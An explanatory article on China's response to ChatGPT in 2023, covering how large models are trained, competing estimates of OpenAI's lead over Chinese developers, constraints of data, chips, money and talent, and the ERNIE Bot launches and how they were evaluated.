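# Hu Yanping on ChatGPT and the gap between Chinese and American large models in 2023

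## Hu Yanping and China's response to ChatGPT

Hu Yanping is a Chinese internet analyst and the founder of the Data Center of China Internet (DCCI), a firm that gathers market data on the country's internet industry. The American company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. ChatGPT's success started a debate in China about how far the country's artificial intelligence firms trailed OpenAI and whether they could catch up. The debate continued through 2023. In March, OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4, and Baidu, the company behind China's main search engine, presented a rival chatbot, ERNIE Bot.

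By 2017 Hu had been studying the Chinese internet for two decades, according to the state broadcaster CCTV (2017). Han (2017), in *China's Internet control*, interviewed him that March for CGTN, the broadcaster's international channel. Hu argued that China's internet industry was big but not strong. He said its main achievements were all in applications such as e-commerce and communication services, while China lacked certain technologies it needed for lasting innovation and cyber security. He wanted the country to rethink its strategy and narrow the gap with advanced countries. He defended adequate state control of the internet, but said that in five or ten years better technology would turn the Firewall, the system with which China blocks foreign websites, into a "Firenet" that filters more precisely and lets ordinary information through.

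Hu's remark about applications concerned the internet industry as a whole, not large models. He made it more than five years before ChatGPT and may have changed his mind since. Thirteen searches under his name found no essay, interview, talk or post of his from 2023. Such texts may exist, because the searches did not cover several outlets where a Chinese internet analyst might publish, such as Huxiu, The Paper, Sina and NetEase. Without one, his views on OpenAI's lead and on ERNIE Bot remain undocumented, so the following account of that year's debate relies on people who are on record in it.

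### What a large model is and how developers train it

The central term in the Chinese debate was 大模型, "large model". It usually means a neural network with billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine what the network does) trained on very large amounts of text or other data. *人工智能大模型* (2023), an essay in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*, treats the term as equivalent to the English "foundation model" and includes models that handle images as well as language. To illustrate the lack of an agreed definition, it borrows a line from the poet Su Shi about a mountain that looks like a ridge from the front and a peak from the side.

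Training begins with a stage that developers call pre-training. Software cuts a huge body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model reads a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then compares this guess with the token that actually follows and shifts the parameters slightly, so that the right token would have received a higher probability. In symbols, training minimises

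L = − Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where xₜ is the token at position t and the sum runs over the whole training text. Nobody has to label anything by hand, because the text itself supplies the right answers.

Learning to predict the next token also enables such a model to write. *ChatGPT及生成式人工智能现状及未来发展方向* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2023), a review from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, distinguishes discriminative models, which estimate the probability of a label given some data, from generative models, which learn a joint probability distribution. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. A model that predicts the next token well has therefore learned a distribution over entire texts, and it can produce a new text by drawing one token after another.

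A pre-trained model continues text and does not necessarily answer questions. Users of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in May 2020, worked around this by writing prompts that contained an instruction or a few worked examples. The model then continued the pattern without any change to its parameters. Zhang and colleagues count this "in-context learning" among the three key techniques behind ChatGPT, along with pre-training and reinforcement learning from human feedback.

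Human feedback turned the text predictor into a usable chatbot. First, people write good answers to sample requests, and the model learns to imitate them. Next, the model produces several answers to the same request, and people rank them. A second network, the reward model, learns from the rankings to give each answer a score r. Its training assumes that the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Finally, the chatbot answers new requests, and the training program adjusts it towards answers that score highly. A penalty keeps it from drifting too far from the model it started as, since otherwise it might learn to produce odd texts that score highly but that people don't like.

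Zhu and Liu (2024), in *大型语言模型行业图谱*, a report from Tsinghua University, attribute much of ChatGPT's success to this stage. OpenAI applied it to GPT-3.5, and in their account the model then adapted better to new instructions, an improvement that did not depend on adding parameters alone. A Chinese company therefore needed both a strong base model and the people and procedures to turn human judgements into training signals.

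Both jobs take data, compute and talent, in different proportions. Data determines the range of languages, facts and styles that a model can pick up in pre-training, while the human rankings, a far smaller set, shape how it responds. Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run the model. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and learned from about 300 billion tokens. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so GPT-3 needed about 3 × 10²³ operations. A single chip that sustains a hundred trillion operations a second would need about a hundred years to do this. A thousand such chips, working together with no loss of efficiency, would need about five weeks.

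In February 2023, the Chinese research-data service AMiner examined the careers of the people behind ChatGPT for its *ChatGPT team background research report* (2023). It counted only 87 people, with an average age of 32. Fourteen had studied at Stanford and ten at Berkeley, and ten had come from Google. Three had earned their first degrees at Tsinghua, in Beijing. The team held bachelor's, master's and doctoral degrees in fairly even numbers. AMiner concluded that young people who are often seen as lacking research experience can make major breakthroughs in frontier technology.

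That finding was encouraging for Chinese readers, since it seems that a large company could assemble a team of 87 in a few months. It was perhaps too encouraging, because Zhu and Liu also list heavy funding, strong computing support and a change of strategy at OpenAI among the reasons for its success, and a headcount doesn't measure any of these.

### The first reactions, from December 2022 to spring 2023

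OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in mainland China, but researchers there found ways to use it. Zhang Xiangyu, who led basic research at the computer-vision company Megvii, told the Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Bao (2023) that he tried it every day. He was more interested in its reasoning than its knowledge, and its reasoning far exceeded his expectations. He said it followed a conversation over many turns, worked out indirect references and handled chains of reasoning well. Other users were less impressed with its Chinese, and some whom What's on Weibo followed thought it missed nuances, for instance when telling jokes.

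Most Chinese companies kept quiet until February. In a lecture for the Sichuan University library that March, Hu Lin (2023), who shares only a surname with Hu Yanping, compared their announcements with events in the United States. Google had declared an internal "code red" over ChatGPT in December. Microsoft said in January that it would invest billions more dollars in OpenAI, and on 7 February it released a new version of its search engine Bing that used OpenAI's technology. Microsoft's market value rose by more than 80 billion dollars. Google hurried out its own chatbot, Bard, and lost nearly 120 billion dollars in market value after an error in the demonstration. Baidu also announced ERNIE Bot on 7 February, and Alibaba confirmed the next day that it was testing a chatbot.

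By 21 February, every major Chinese technology company was working on a response to ChatGPT, according to Zhang (2023) in *China's ChatGPT Fever*, published in the newsletter ChinaTalk. In March, China Daily reported Tencent's plans, which its president, Martin Lau, had discussed on a call with the media.

| Company or founder | Plans by March 2023 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu | ERNIE Bot, open to the public from March, at first inside Baidu's search service | Wenhui Bao |
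| Alibaba | A chatbot from its research institute, the DAMO Academy, already in testing among employees | Wenhui Bao |
| Tencent | Investment in foundation models and a gradual release of its own version | China Daily |
| iFlytek | ChatGPT-like technology in its learning devices from May | Wenhui Bao |
| NetEase Youdao | Tools for teaching spoken language and marking essays | Wenhui Bao |
| Wang Huiwen, co-founder of the takeaway app Meituan | A return from retirement to build a Chinese OpenAI | Zhang |

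The plans differ a good deal in ambition. iFlytek and Youdao wanted the technology for their existing educational products, while Tencent and Wang spoke of building the underlying models. JD.com and Huawei confirmed only that they were developing something, and Tencent at first said only that its research was making orderly progress. *Wenhui Bao* guessed from leaked screenshots that Alibaba might tie its model to its workplace app DingTalk. The newspaper thought ChatGPT had caught the industry somewhat off guard. iFlytek may be a partial exception, since it said it had stepped up its work on generative pre-trained models in December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release.

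*Chinese views on ChatGPT and Baidu's upcoming alternative*, published in the newsletter Pekingnology, reprinted an exchange from a Baidu earnings call in which a Citi analyst asked about the new opportunities. Robin Li, Baidu's chief executive, replied that the company was "obviously excited". The newsletter also quoted a *Wall Street Journal* column that considered it an open question whether ERNIE Bot could revive Baidu's stagnant advertising revenue.

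Officials and academics saw more at stake than advertising. Zhang reported in ChinaTalk that Beijing's municipal government was planning to support domestic language models. In CGTN's *Expert view on ChatGPT mania* (2023), Yu Yang, an assistant professor at Tsinghua, argued that a country's development would from now on depend on whether it could build AI-based digital infrastructure of this quality. That was a very large claim when ChatGPT was less than three months old, but it shows how quickly a consumer product had become a matter of national strategy.

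### Breakthrough or next step

Chinese experts disagreed about what OpenAI had achieved. Yuan Jinghui, a computer scientist and founder of the Beijing start-up OneFlow, was enthusiastic. Jiang reported in the *South China Morning Post* that Yuan and Duan Yitao, Youdao's chief scientist, discussed whether ChatGPT deserved comparison with the 1969 moon landing on a panel hosted by Sina. Yuan thought it did, because the machine's command of language had improved so much.

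In Peking University's *PKU Professor* (2023), Xue Lan of Tsinghua attributed ChatGPT's popularity to a huge social need. ChatGPT could chat, answer questions and solve problems, and its answers were coherent and partly logical, unlike the stilted exchanges people knew from earlier systems. This explanation would hold even if the underlying technique were old.

The sceptics took up that point about technique. In China Daily's *Is ChatGPT a high-tech breakthrough?*, one of three experts granted that the chatbot was powerful but called it "high-tech progress, not a revolution", and noted that OpenAI had built it on its existing GPT-3 family of models. The chronology supports this reading. OpenAI had opened GPT-3 to outside programmers in June 2020, nearly two and a half years before ChatGPT appeared, so anyone who had worked with it could recognise most of the technology behind the chatbot.

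The two camps were partly answering different questions. The sceptics had the better case on method, since ChatGPT combined known parts with an extra round of training. But Zhang Xiangyu's daily tests are better evidence of what the product could do than where its methods came from, because he knew the field and ChatGPT still surprised him. A company deciding whether to build a rival had to care mostly about ChatGPT's abilities, and the rush in February suggests that Chinese companies did.

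The sceptical view was also risky in practice, because people who saw ChatGPT as merely the next step could assume that others would soon repeat it. Zhao Hejuan, founder of the technology news company TMTPost, saw such complacency around her. In *Beware of the Widening Gap in the AI Field*, published on 10 February, Zhao (2023) told Chinese firms to stop dwelling on past achievements because only the next innovation mattered.

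Chinese developers faced state censorship, an obstacle that OpenAI did not have. Many of the bloggers and commenters covered by What's on Weibo thought a service like ChatGPT would be harder to develop in China, where the authorities closely monitor and censor online speech. ChatGPT gave answers on history, politics and current events that would be censored on the Chinese internet, and some users accused it of double standards in how it handled such requests. Yu Yang, though enthusiastic, also listed legal compliance and the management of online information among the difficulties.

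A search engine can drop a forbidden page from its results, but a chatbot writes a new answer each time, so its developer has no complete list of texts to block. The developer can clean the training data, use human feedback to teach the model to refuse, or filter the model's output. Each method takes work and can suppress harmless answers. A few months later, Zhang, Yang and Xu still listed safe and controllable output among the field's unsolved problems, along with deeper understanding and models that are cheaper to run.

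## How far ahead OpenAI was, and what Chinese firms lacked

Hu Yanping's 2023 views are undocumented, but others in the industry estimated OpenAI's lead, some in years and some in model generations (GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 is one generation). Their estimates are hard to compare because people in the debate used "gap" in at least four senses.

### Four meanings of "gap"

A gap in time is the number of months between one developer reaching a certain level and another reaching it. A gap in generations is the number of steps between models in a series, and the time between steps varies widely. ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5, came two and a half years after GPT-3, but GPT-4 followed less than four months later.

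Quality in use depends on whether people notice a difference in their own work. Liu (2023) reported in *China-Made LLMs Lag Far Behind ChatGPT, Industry Sources Say* that Qiu Xipeng, who led work on Fudan University's model Moss, thought Chinese models were similar to ChatGPT as chatbots but would need months to catch up as productivity tools. The rate of improvement is a separate matter, and it determines whether a follower will ever catch up.

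A hypothetical example shows how much these meanings can differ. Suppose a single score measures capability and doubles every six months for everyone, and a follower is always twelve months behind the leader.

| Month | Leader's score | Follower's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 6 | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| 12 | 16 | 4 | 12 |

The follower always scores a quarter as high as the leader, but the absolute difference doubles every six months. In general, with a lag of τ months and a doubling time of d months, the follower's score is 2^(−τ/d) of the leader's. A user whose work requires a score of 4 sees a large gap at month 0 and none at month 12, when both models can do the work.

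Now suppose the follower improves slightly faster, doubling every five months. After thirty months the leader stands at 128 and the follower at 64. The lag has halved to six months, while the difference has grown from 3 to 64. The follower draws level after five years. For more than four of those years, observers could truthfully report that the gap was narrowing or widening, depending on whether they measured the lag or the difference.

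No single score measures a model's ability, and a badly chosen one can hide the gap between Chinese and American models. The number of parameters, for example, doesn't reflect the amount and quality of the text a model learns from, which also affect its ability, or the training with human feedback that made ChatGPT usable. GovAI, a British research organisation, used parameter count as a rough proxy for performance. By its account, Chinese developers took only about a year after GPT-3's announcement to release larger models, PanGu-α with 207 billion parameters and Yuan 1.0 with 245 billion, against GPT-3's 175 billion, which would put China ahead well before ChatGPT existed.

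### Estimates from 2023

In May 2023 Yang Zhiming, founder of the Huawei-backed company iDeepWise, told Liu that Chinese models were one to two generations behind OpenAI, including in knowledge and learning ability. He considered time a poor measure of the gap because OpenAI would develop faster and faster. As in the example above, a twelve-month lag represents more progress when the leader speeds up. *The Economist* estimated the gap that year at two to three years, according to a Chinese summary by the news site BlockTempo.

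In *Basic Scientific Breakthroughs Are Key to LLM Development, AI Expert Says*, Sun Maosong of Tsinghua University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence told Jin (2023) in July that ChatGPT's launch had widened the gap. Half a year of trying to catch up had narrowed it somewhat, he said, but there had been no qualitative change. He gave no number for the size of the gap.

In November 2023, at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, Zhou Hongyi estimated the gap at one to one and a half years. Zhou founded the security company 360, which had its own model to sell. Global Times' *ChatGPT leads Chinese firms by 1-1.5 years, but inferior in application innovation* (2023) reported the figure under a headline about "industry insiders", but it came from Zhou alone. His estimate would put Chinese firms where OpenAI had been between May and November 2022, at best level with the original ChatGPT.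 At the same conference, iFlytek announced that it wanted to match GPT-4 in most respects in the first half of 2024, roughly ten to fifteen months after GPT-4's release, although a company's target is weaker evidence than a test.

Dou Dejing, an adjunct professor at Tsinghua who had worked at Baidu, said in December that the best Chinese models had reached GPT-3.5's level and that the gap with GPT-4 was narrowing. Global Times' *Technical gap between China's AI large models with GPT-4 is narrowing* (2023) also quoted Shen Yang, another Tsinghua professor, who thought a new iteration of models arrived every six to twelve months. At that pace, the one to two generations Yang Zhiming described would take six months to two years.

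Zhou's and Dou's judgements therefore agree on a gap of about a year, and Yang's range includes that figure. *The Economist* was more pessimistic. Baidu's founder, Robin Li, was far more optimistic, declaring in October that his company had caught up with GPT-4, according to Fortune's *Baidu claims its Ernie AI chatbot is now as good as ChatGPT* (2023). None of the independent estimates came with a test or a calculation, so their rough agreement may partly reflect conventional wisdom. They also compared products the public could see. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before releasing it, so outsiders could easily underestimate its lead by that much.

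### Data

Fortune (2023) reported in August that, before ChatGPT, experts had argued that China's huge population and the personal data it supplied gave the country an inherent advantage in training AI. This argument assumes that one kind of data can replace another. Purchase records help train a system that recommends products, but a language model needs good writing on many subjects.

Zhang Zhihua, a machine-learning researcher at Peking University, was more cautious in an analysis dated 12 April 2023. He thought China could solve its data problem in general, because it had rich raw material and plenty of people to clean and label it. For language, however, he called Chinese data a main obstacle, because the Chinese internet was split into separate domains and its text was of poor quality. Tian Feng of the AI company SenseTime also mentioned the cost of data. He told Liu that leading companies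 and national laboratories should jointly build the world's largest open Chinese dataset.

In an interview with Zhang Ni and Yang Shasha, *环球时报专访AI业内人士* (2023), Zhou Hongyi wondered how OpenAI had got from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 with only 100,000 training questions, and suspected that this was its most important secret. As he understood it, many companies had used several million without very good results. His numbers are hearsay, but if they are even roughly right, Chinese firms did not know which examples to choose, and collecting more would not have helped much.

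The shortage of good Chinese text also matters less if a model can learn from English. Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, made this argument on a Beijing panel in March 2024, translated in *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?* (Bit Wise, 2024). He expected machine translation or later tools to bridge the two languages. English was still a weak point for Chinese models. When the University of Hong Kong's *中美大语言模型竞逐* compared 16 models in the first half of 2024, American models took the top three places in English. That result doesn't show that data was the cause, though, because a model with better training would also have scored higher. The strong Chinese models that followed suggest that Li Hang and Zhang Zhihua were right that the data problem was solvable.

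### Compute and money

The argument that compute was the bottleneck rests on American export controls. In October 2022, the US government restricted sales to China of the most powerful chips for training large models and of equipment for making advanced chips. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) describes these controls and ChatGPT's release a month later as "dual shocks" for Chinese developers.

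The 2022 controls began less than two months before ChatGPT appeared, too late to explain why no Chinese company had built something like it first. Chinese developers had also found enough chips in 2021 to train models with more parameters than GPT-3. American pressure had started earlier, under the first Trump administration, with Huawei as the best-known target (Guancha, *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China*, 2026). But the 2022 controls mainly affected how fast China could catch up.

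Zhang Zhihua said that compute was a weakness China could hardly fix in the short term because of the chips, and that the lessons had already been very painful. Ren Bobing of the investment firm Sinovation Ventures told China Daily that Chinese start-ups were strong in product innovation but trailed the United States in computing power.

Zhang Zhen, founder of Beijing Whaty, disagreed. He told Liu that firms could buy "garbage time" at night from cloud providers around the world. A rough calculation suggests this might work for a model of GPT-3's size. If a thousand chips need five weeks of continuous work to train it, they would need fifteen weeks at eight hours a night, plus the time lost in stopping and restarting. The plan looks doubtful for a much larger model, which would require many thousands of closely connected chips to be idle at the same time.

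Compute also costs money, and several people thought money was the real shortage. Huang Yan of the investment firm Lantern Capital told Liu that no Chinese developer had invested as much as OpenAI and that investors were waiting to see what happened. Megvii's chief executive, Yin Qi, contrasted American funds for long-term innovation with the pressure on Chinese companies to earn money soon. In *China Daily*, Zhou Ming, founder of a Chinese language-model start-up, advised start-ups not to "burn money" chasing the largest models but to train one for several tens of millions of yuan and sell personalised services. This was sensible advice for a small company, but China would not have caught up with OpenAI if all its companies had followed it.

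Chen and Zhang's *中美人工智能发展各有什么优势* (2024) cites a report that venture investment in AI in 2023 came to 70 billion dollars in the United States and 15 billion in China. Xu Jiuping, a professor at Sichuan University who still put the overall gap at more than a year, discussed the difference in funding in the article.

In January 2025 the Hangzhou start-up DeepSeek cast doubt on how much chips and money mattered when it released R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, first previewed four months earlier. DeepSeek had trained the underlying model, V3, on 2,048 H800 chips, which the American chipmaker Nvidia had slowed down to comply with the export rules. Training took about 2.8 million chip-hours, which DeepSeek priced at 5.6 million dollars.

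That price covers the final training run and leaves out earlier experiments, staff and chip purchases. Chinese firms could buy the H800 legally until the United States tightened its rules in October 2023. R1 shows that a skilled team could get close to the frontier with far less compute than most people had assumed. But a competitor with more chips can adopt the same savings and then train a larger model, so R1 is not evidence that compute had stopped mattering.

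By January 2026, leading Chinese developers were naming limited computing capacity and the export controls as key hurdles. The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* reported that American infrastructure was ten to a hundred times larger, so Chinese companies had to concentrate their resources on current projects. Li Hang had called the computing bottleneck a relatively short-term problem in 2024, but Zhang Zhihua's more pessimistic view has held up better. Money has become easier to find. 钛媒体's *智谱回A前夜* reported that the market value of Zhipu, a Beijing model developer, passed one trillion Hong Kong dollars in June 2026, but capital helps less when a company isn't allowed to buy the chips it wants.

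### Talent

Zhang Zhihua thought the main problem was a shortage of people who had mastered both algorithms and engineering, which he traced to the way Chinese universities worked. In his view, Chinese researchers were strong in computer vision, where an image poses the same problem in any country, but weaker in language processing and reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results. Reinforcement learning requires a solid grounding in probability, and he thought Chinese universities could offer almost no advanced courses in it. He considered this a serious weakness because he regarded ChatGPT as a triumph of reinforcement learning applied to language.

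He also thought that people could teach themselves algorithms but could only learn large-scale engineering on large machines, so the shortage of compute made the shortage of talent worse. He proposed a public national platform with compute and data, so that people outside the big institutions could practise. He also proposed doctoral training that rewarded solving important problems instead of finishing projects or publishing papers.

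His explanation assumes that a few outstanding people matter more than many good ones. The ChatGPT team's small size supports this, and AMiner found that five of its members were on a 2023 list of the world's most influential AI scholars. On the 2022 list, which Chen and Zhang cite, the United States had 57.3 per cent of the entries and China 11.6 per cent. China did better on counts of papers. Zhang Hongjiang, founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, told the 2024 panel that MIT ranked only tenth worldwide for AI publications, behind nine Chinese institutions. He concluded that China had plenty of talent and had to turn quantity into quality.

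The presence of Tsinghua graduates on ChatGPT's team suggests that China lacked top people partly because some of those it had educated went to work elsewhere. Some have since come back. Yao Shunyu, formerly of OpenAI, became Tencent's chief AI scientist in December 2025, according to Zheng and Liao in *Tencent Pushes Back on AI Lag Criticism, Calling AI a 'Long-Term Game'*.

DeepSeek's R1 is harder to square with Zhang Zhihua's account, because its main advance was in reinforcement learning, the field in which he had found China so weak. For each problem, the model writes a group of answers. A program checks them and gives each a reward rᵢ, for example 1 for a correct result and 0 for a wrong one. The training program then calculates

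Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group,

and makes answers with a positive Aᵢ more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If three of four answers are wrong, the correct one gets a strong push. Many earlier methods trained a second large network to estimate how well the model could be expected to do. DeepSeek used the group's average instead and saved the compute. One excellent team doesn't refute a claim about scarcity, but it does show that the shortage was less crippling than Zhang Zhihua feared.

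### Vision and basic science

Bao Yungang of the Chinese Academy of Sciences said visionary leaders, top teams and sizeable funding were among the reasons for OpenAI's lead. He also credited its 2019 change from a non-profit into a company that capped investors' profits at 100 times their stake. In *China's ChatGPT quandary the result of a lack of vision*, Jiang also cites Liang Zheng, a technology-policy scholar at Tsinghua, who said that no Chinese company was investing heavily in fundamental research or taking "the step from 0 to 1".

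The December 2022 blog essay *What is hindering domestic teams from researching products like ChatGPT?* describes how a company might discourage new ideas. Anyone who proposes one has to answer three questions: which customer can use it, how much money it will make, and why nobody else has thought of it. The last question is the most damaging because it makes originality count against a proposal. The essay partly blames habits from years of catching up. It also argues that Chinese firms have less profit to spend on research that may take years to pay off, because they mostly sell to a home market that is smaller than the American and European ones.

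Bao himself raised the good objection that one could ask Stanford and MIT the same question. Google is an even better example. It had money, talent and a strong research tradition, and its researchers had invented the transformer, the network design GPT models use, yet ChatGPT caught it unprepared. OpenAI stood out for its persistence with one approach. Zhou Hongyi wanted to ask its founders why they had carried on so firmly after GPT-1 and GPT-2 met a poor response. Of the explanations from 2023, vision best fits the fact that American institutions fell behind too, but it is also the easiest to claim in hindsight.

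Sun Maosong also called competition at the frontier a competition for talent, but he put basic science first. He told Jin that nobody yet understood how ChatGPT worked and that even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had admitted this. Basic science is a weak explanation of OpenAI's lead, because OpenAI had evidently built ChatGPT without that understanding. Sun's case was stronger about the future, since he expected a theory of large models to make the next generation of AI possible.

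Chinese research has gained standing since then. In February 2026 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence became the second Chinese large-model team to publish in *Nature*, after DeepSeek, according to Geopolitechs' *BAAI Chairman Huang Tiejun*. But the complaint about caution persists. The subtitle of Huang (2025), *China's AI Path and the Needham Question*, describes the country's path as "From 1 to 10, Not 0 to 1", and the investor site Longport's summary of a January 2026 summit concludes that China most lacks "tolerance for uncertainty". R1 partly fits this pattern. DeepSeek developed and published its own method, but o1 had already shown that this kind of model was worth building.

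### The gap in 2026

ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) reports that the January summit brought together Zhipu, Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent. Justin Lin, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance that a Chinese company would overtake OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at less than 20 per cent. Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, warned that the gap might be widening, even though recent Chinese releases made it seem to be narrowing.

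Those releases were mostly open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that others can run and adapt them. In late 2026 the best open-weight models are Chinese, and they are some months behind the leading American models. In an online Q&A in November, Tencent's developers said they were getting as much as they could out of their existing resources to catch up with the frontier, and that their next model would be significantly larger, according to DoNews' *姚顺雨团队120分钟 AMA*.

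A lag of months is shorter than the year or more Zhou Hongyi estimated in 2023. Tang Jie may still be right, because models now improve faster, and a lag of a few months can mean a bigger difference between two systems than a year once did. Yang Zhiming warned of this in May 2023, when he declined to measure OpenAI's lead in time.

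## ERNIE Bot and the other early Chinese models

Most estimates of OpenAI's lead in 2023 rested on impressions of a few Chinese chatbots, of which Baidu's ERNIE Bot was the best known. Hu Yanping's opinion of it is not on record. Journalists, analysts and users published widely differing opinions within weeks of its launch, though some of them had not tried it.

A company's demonstration shows that its system produced certain outputs at least once. It is a poor guide to how often the system fails, because the company picks the questions. When a company claims to have matched a rival but publishes no test, outsiders mainly learn which product it wants to be compared with. An outside test that gives both systems the same questions can support a comparison, but only for questions of that kind. Ordinary users ask questions that no developer prepared for, but each user sees a small sample of answers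 and rarely records how many were right.

### The launch of March 2023

Expectations for ERNIE Bot were low. *Countdown to ERNIE* (Zhang, 2023), published two days before the launch, cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that Baidu employees were deeply uneasy about the rush. Some told the newspaper they had been selling their Baidu shares. Zhang also quoted a sceptic who could not imagine that Baidu had secretly had something better than ChatGPT all along.

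On 16 March, Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, presented ERNIE Bot at a livestreamed press conference. The demonstration covered five abilities: literary writing, business copy, mathematical reasoning, comprehension of Chinese, and multimodal output (pictures and other media as well as text). ITPro's *Baidu unveils 'Ernie' AI, but can it compete with Western AI rivals?* reports that Baidu used pre-recorded videos, whereas OpenAI had shown GPT-4 in a livestream. Li said that Baidu's expectations for the chatbot were "close to ChatGPT or even GPT-4". He also showed that it would ask users to rephrase questions it did not understand.

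The recording mattered because viewers couldn't rule out that Baidu had kept only the best of several attempts, though nothing indicates that it did. Suppose a chatbot gives a good answer half the time, and the presenter wants one good answer for each of five abilities. A live demonstration with one attempt at each would have about a 3 per cent chance of showing five good answers. Recording five attempts at each and keeping only the best would raise that chance to about 85 per cent.

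The choice of questions matters too. At another presentation, covered by the news site Huanqiu, ERNIE Bot wrote two acrostic poems and drew pictures for the idiom 车水马龙. The idiom means heavy traffic, but its characters are literally "cart, water, horse, dragon", so a system that read them one by one might well draw a dragon. Huanqiu took such examples as signs of a deep understanding of Chinese language and culture. They are some evidence of that, but the idiom is common and a developer could easily prepare for it.

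Baidu's shares fell by 10 per cent after the announcement and closed 6.4 per cent down. Zhang (2023) reported in *Baidu's ERNIE* that the lack of a live demonstration had caused disappointment. Only 650 of Baidu's business partners had received access codes, although some Chinese media outlets had tried the chatbot, with mixed success. Most investors had therefore seen the same videos as everyone else, so the fall in the share price is better evidence of what they had hoped for than of the model's quality.

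Some specialists thought the reaction was too harsh. *“文心一言”发布* (2023), a Chinese brokerage report on the launch, advised readers not to be overly pessimistic. It found ERNIE Bot weak at grasping context, reasoning logically and handling long conversations, but good enough at writing copy to lower costs for businesses. It also expected the bot to improve as more people received invitations and Baidu learned from their conversations. China Policy's *Baidu chat bot may not be as bad as everyone thinks* summarises a more favourable view from Xin Haiguang, a technology journalist at the *21st Century Business Herald*. He argued that ERNIE Bot was surprisingly close to ChatGPT, and that China was much nearer to the frontier in this field than in chip design. He also pointed out that Google, Amazon and Meta were scrambling to compete with ChatGPT too.

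Around the end of March, thousands of people, including Elon Musk, called for a six-month pause in developing stronger models. The China Project's *How good is Ernie, China’s answer to ChatGPT?* joked that six months might be all Baidu needed to catch up, a much more optimistic view than Baidu's share price suggested.

Early accounts of using ERNIE Bot were anecdotal. In *My Chat with Ernie, a Chinese Chat Bot* (2023), a blogger at the American software company MathWorks asked it who had coined the term "embarrassingly parallel", which computer scientists use for a job that splits easily into independent parts. In Google Translate's version, the reply began with a question about who had coined "the embarrassing word parallel", then expressed regret for an unfortunate misunderstanding. The blogger compared this to Eliza, a 1960s chatbot that turned users' statements back into questions. Microsoft's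 ChatGPT-based chatbot had also got the question wrong. The blogger doesn't speak Chinese, so the translation may have caused some of the confusion.

### The claim to have matched GPT-4

Seven months later, on 17 October 2023, Li presented ERNIE 4.0 in a converted steel mill in Beijing. This time he gave the model questions and complicated puzzles on stage, and he said it had matched GPT-4 in sophistication and general capabilities. The new format removed the main objection to the March launch, but Baidu still chose the questions. OpenAI had at least published scores with GPT-4, including a simulated bar exam on which GPT-3.5 scored in the bottom tenth of candidates and GPT-4 in the top tenth. OpenAI had produced those figures itself, but other people could check them using the same kind of exam.

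Fortune put ERNIE Bot at more than 45 million users, against an estimated 180 million for ChatGPT. These figures measure reach, not the quality of the models. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in mainland China, so few of ERNIE Bot's users had freely chosen between the two. ERNIE Bot had also been open to the general public for less than seven weeks. ChatGPT had grown faster at that stage, passing 100 million monthly users two months after its release, according to 沈 (2023), a reporter at *Wenhui Bao*.

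An informal comparison, *百度文心4.0 vs OpenAI GPT-4*, gave ERNIE 4.0 and GPT-4 eight tasks covering four abilities. It appears to date from soon after Li's presentation, when ERNIE 3.5 was still the version its author could use. Several tasks involve Chinese wordplay. One uses a sentence about a cyclist who skids in the rain and saves himself, in which the character 把 appears four times in a row. The first belongs to a phrase meaning "in one grab", the second marks the object of the verb, the third is the handlebar, and the fourth is part of the verb "to hold". ERNIE 4.0 explained the sentence, but the author found its analysis too coarse and suspected a lucky guess.

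On a similar sentence built from the character 行, ERNIE 4.0 gave the right meaning without explaining the individual characters. GPT-4 explained them at length but got two points wrong. Another puzzle describes eleven uncles in one long sentence and asks which of them is the thief. In it, the fifth uncle tricks the fourth into stealing money from the sixth uncle's house. GPT-4 failed, although the author thought any primary-school pupil could solve it. The author partly excused the failure, guessing that Chinese made up less than 3 per cent of GPT-4's training data.

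The picture tasks included a poster for an unsweetened green tea. GPT-4 produced images through a separate OpenAI model, DALL-E 3, while ERNIE 4.0 could also generate video. The author explained that a large language model first expands a short drawing request into a detailed description. The author's example was a request to draw 夫妻肺片, a Sichuan beef dish whose name literally means "husband-and-wife lung slices". In the author's view, this step avoids the embarrassing pictures that Baidu's earlier image generator produced.

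The comparison makes Li's claim plausible for Chinese but can't prove it. The only scoring was the author's comments. Many of ERNIE's answers apparently came from a test by Tencent News, whose owner was building a rival model, and for one question the author had to substitute an answer from ERNIE 3.5. Eight tasks are also too few, because if every task has a winner, one of two equally good models will win at least six about 29 per cent of the time.

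### Larger tests

Exam questions are the simplest solution for larger tests, which have thousands of answers to mark. CMMLU, a Chinese set described by the University of Hong Kong's business school, has multiple-choice questions in 67 subjects. A computer can mark these without any judgement, but they don't test whether a model can write a good letter.

For open-ended answers, the school used another language model as the judge. It showed a specially trained version of GPT-3.5 Turbo two models' answers to the same question and had it pick the better one. The school then turned the verdicts into a ranking with the Elo system, which chess players use. In its usual form, a model with rating R_A should beat one with rating R_B with probability

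E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

After each comparison, A's rating changes by K(S − E), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets the size of the step. A 100-point lead means winning about 64 per cent of the time. The method produces a clear ranking, but the ranking depends heavily on the judge. A judge may prefer answers that resemble its own, and GPT-3.5 would struggle to spot errors in an argument it could not have produced.

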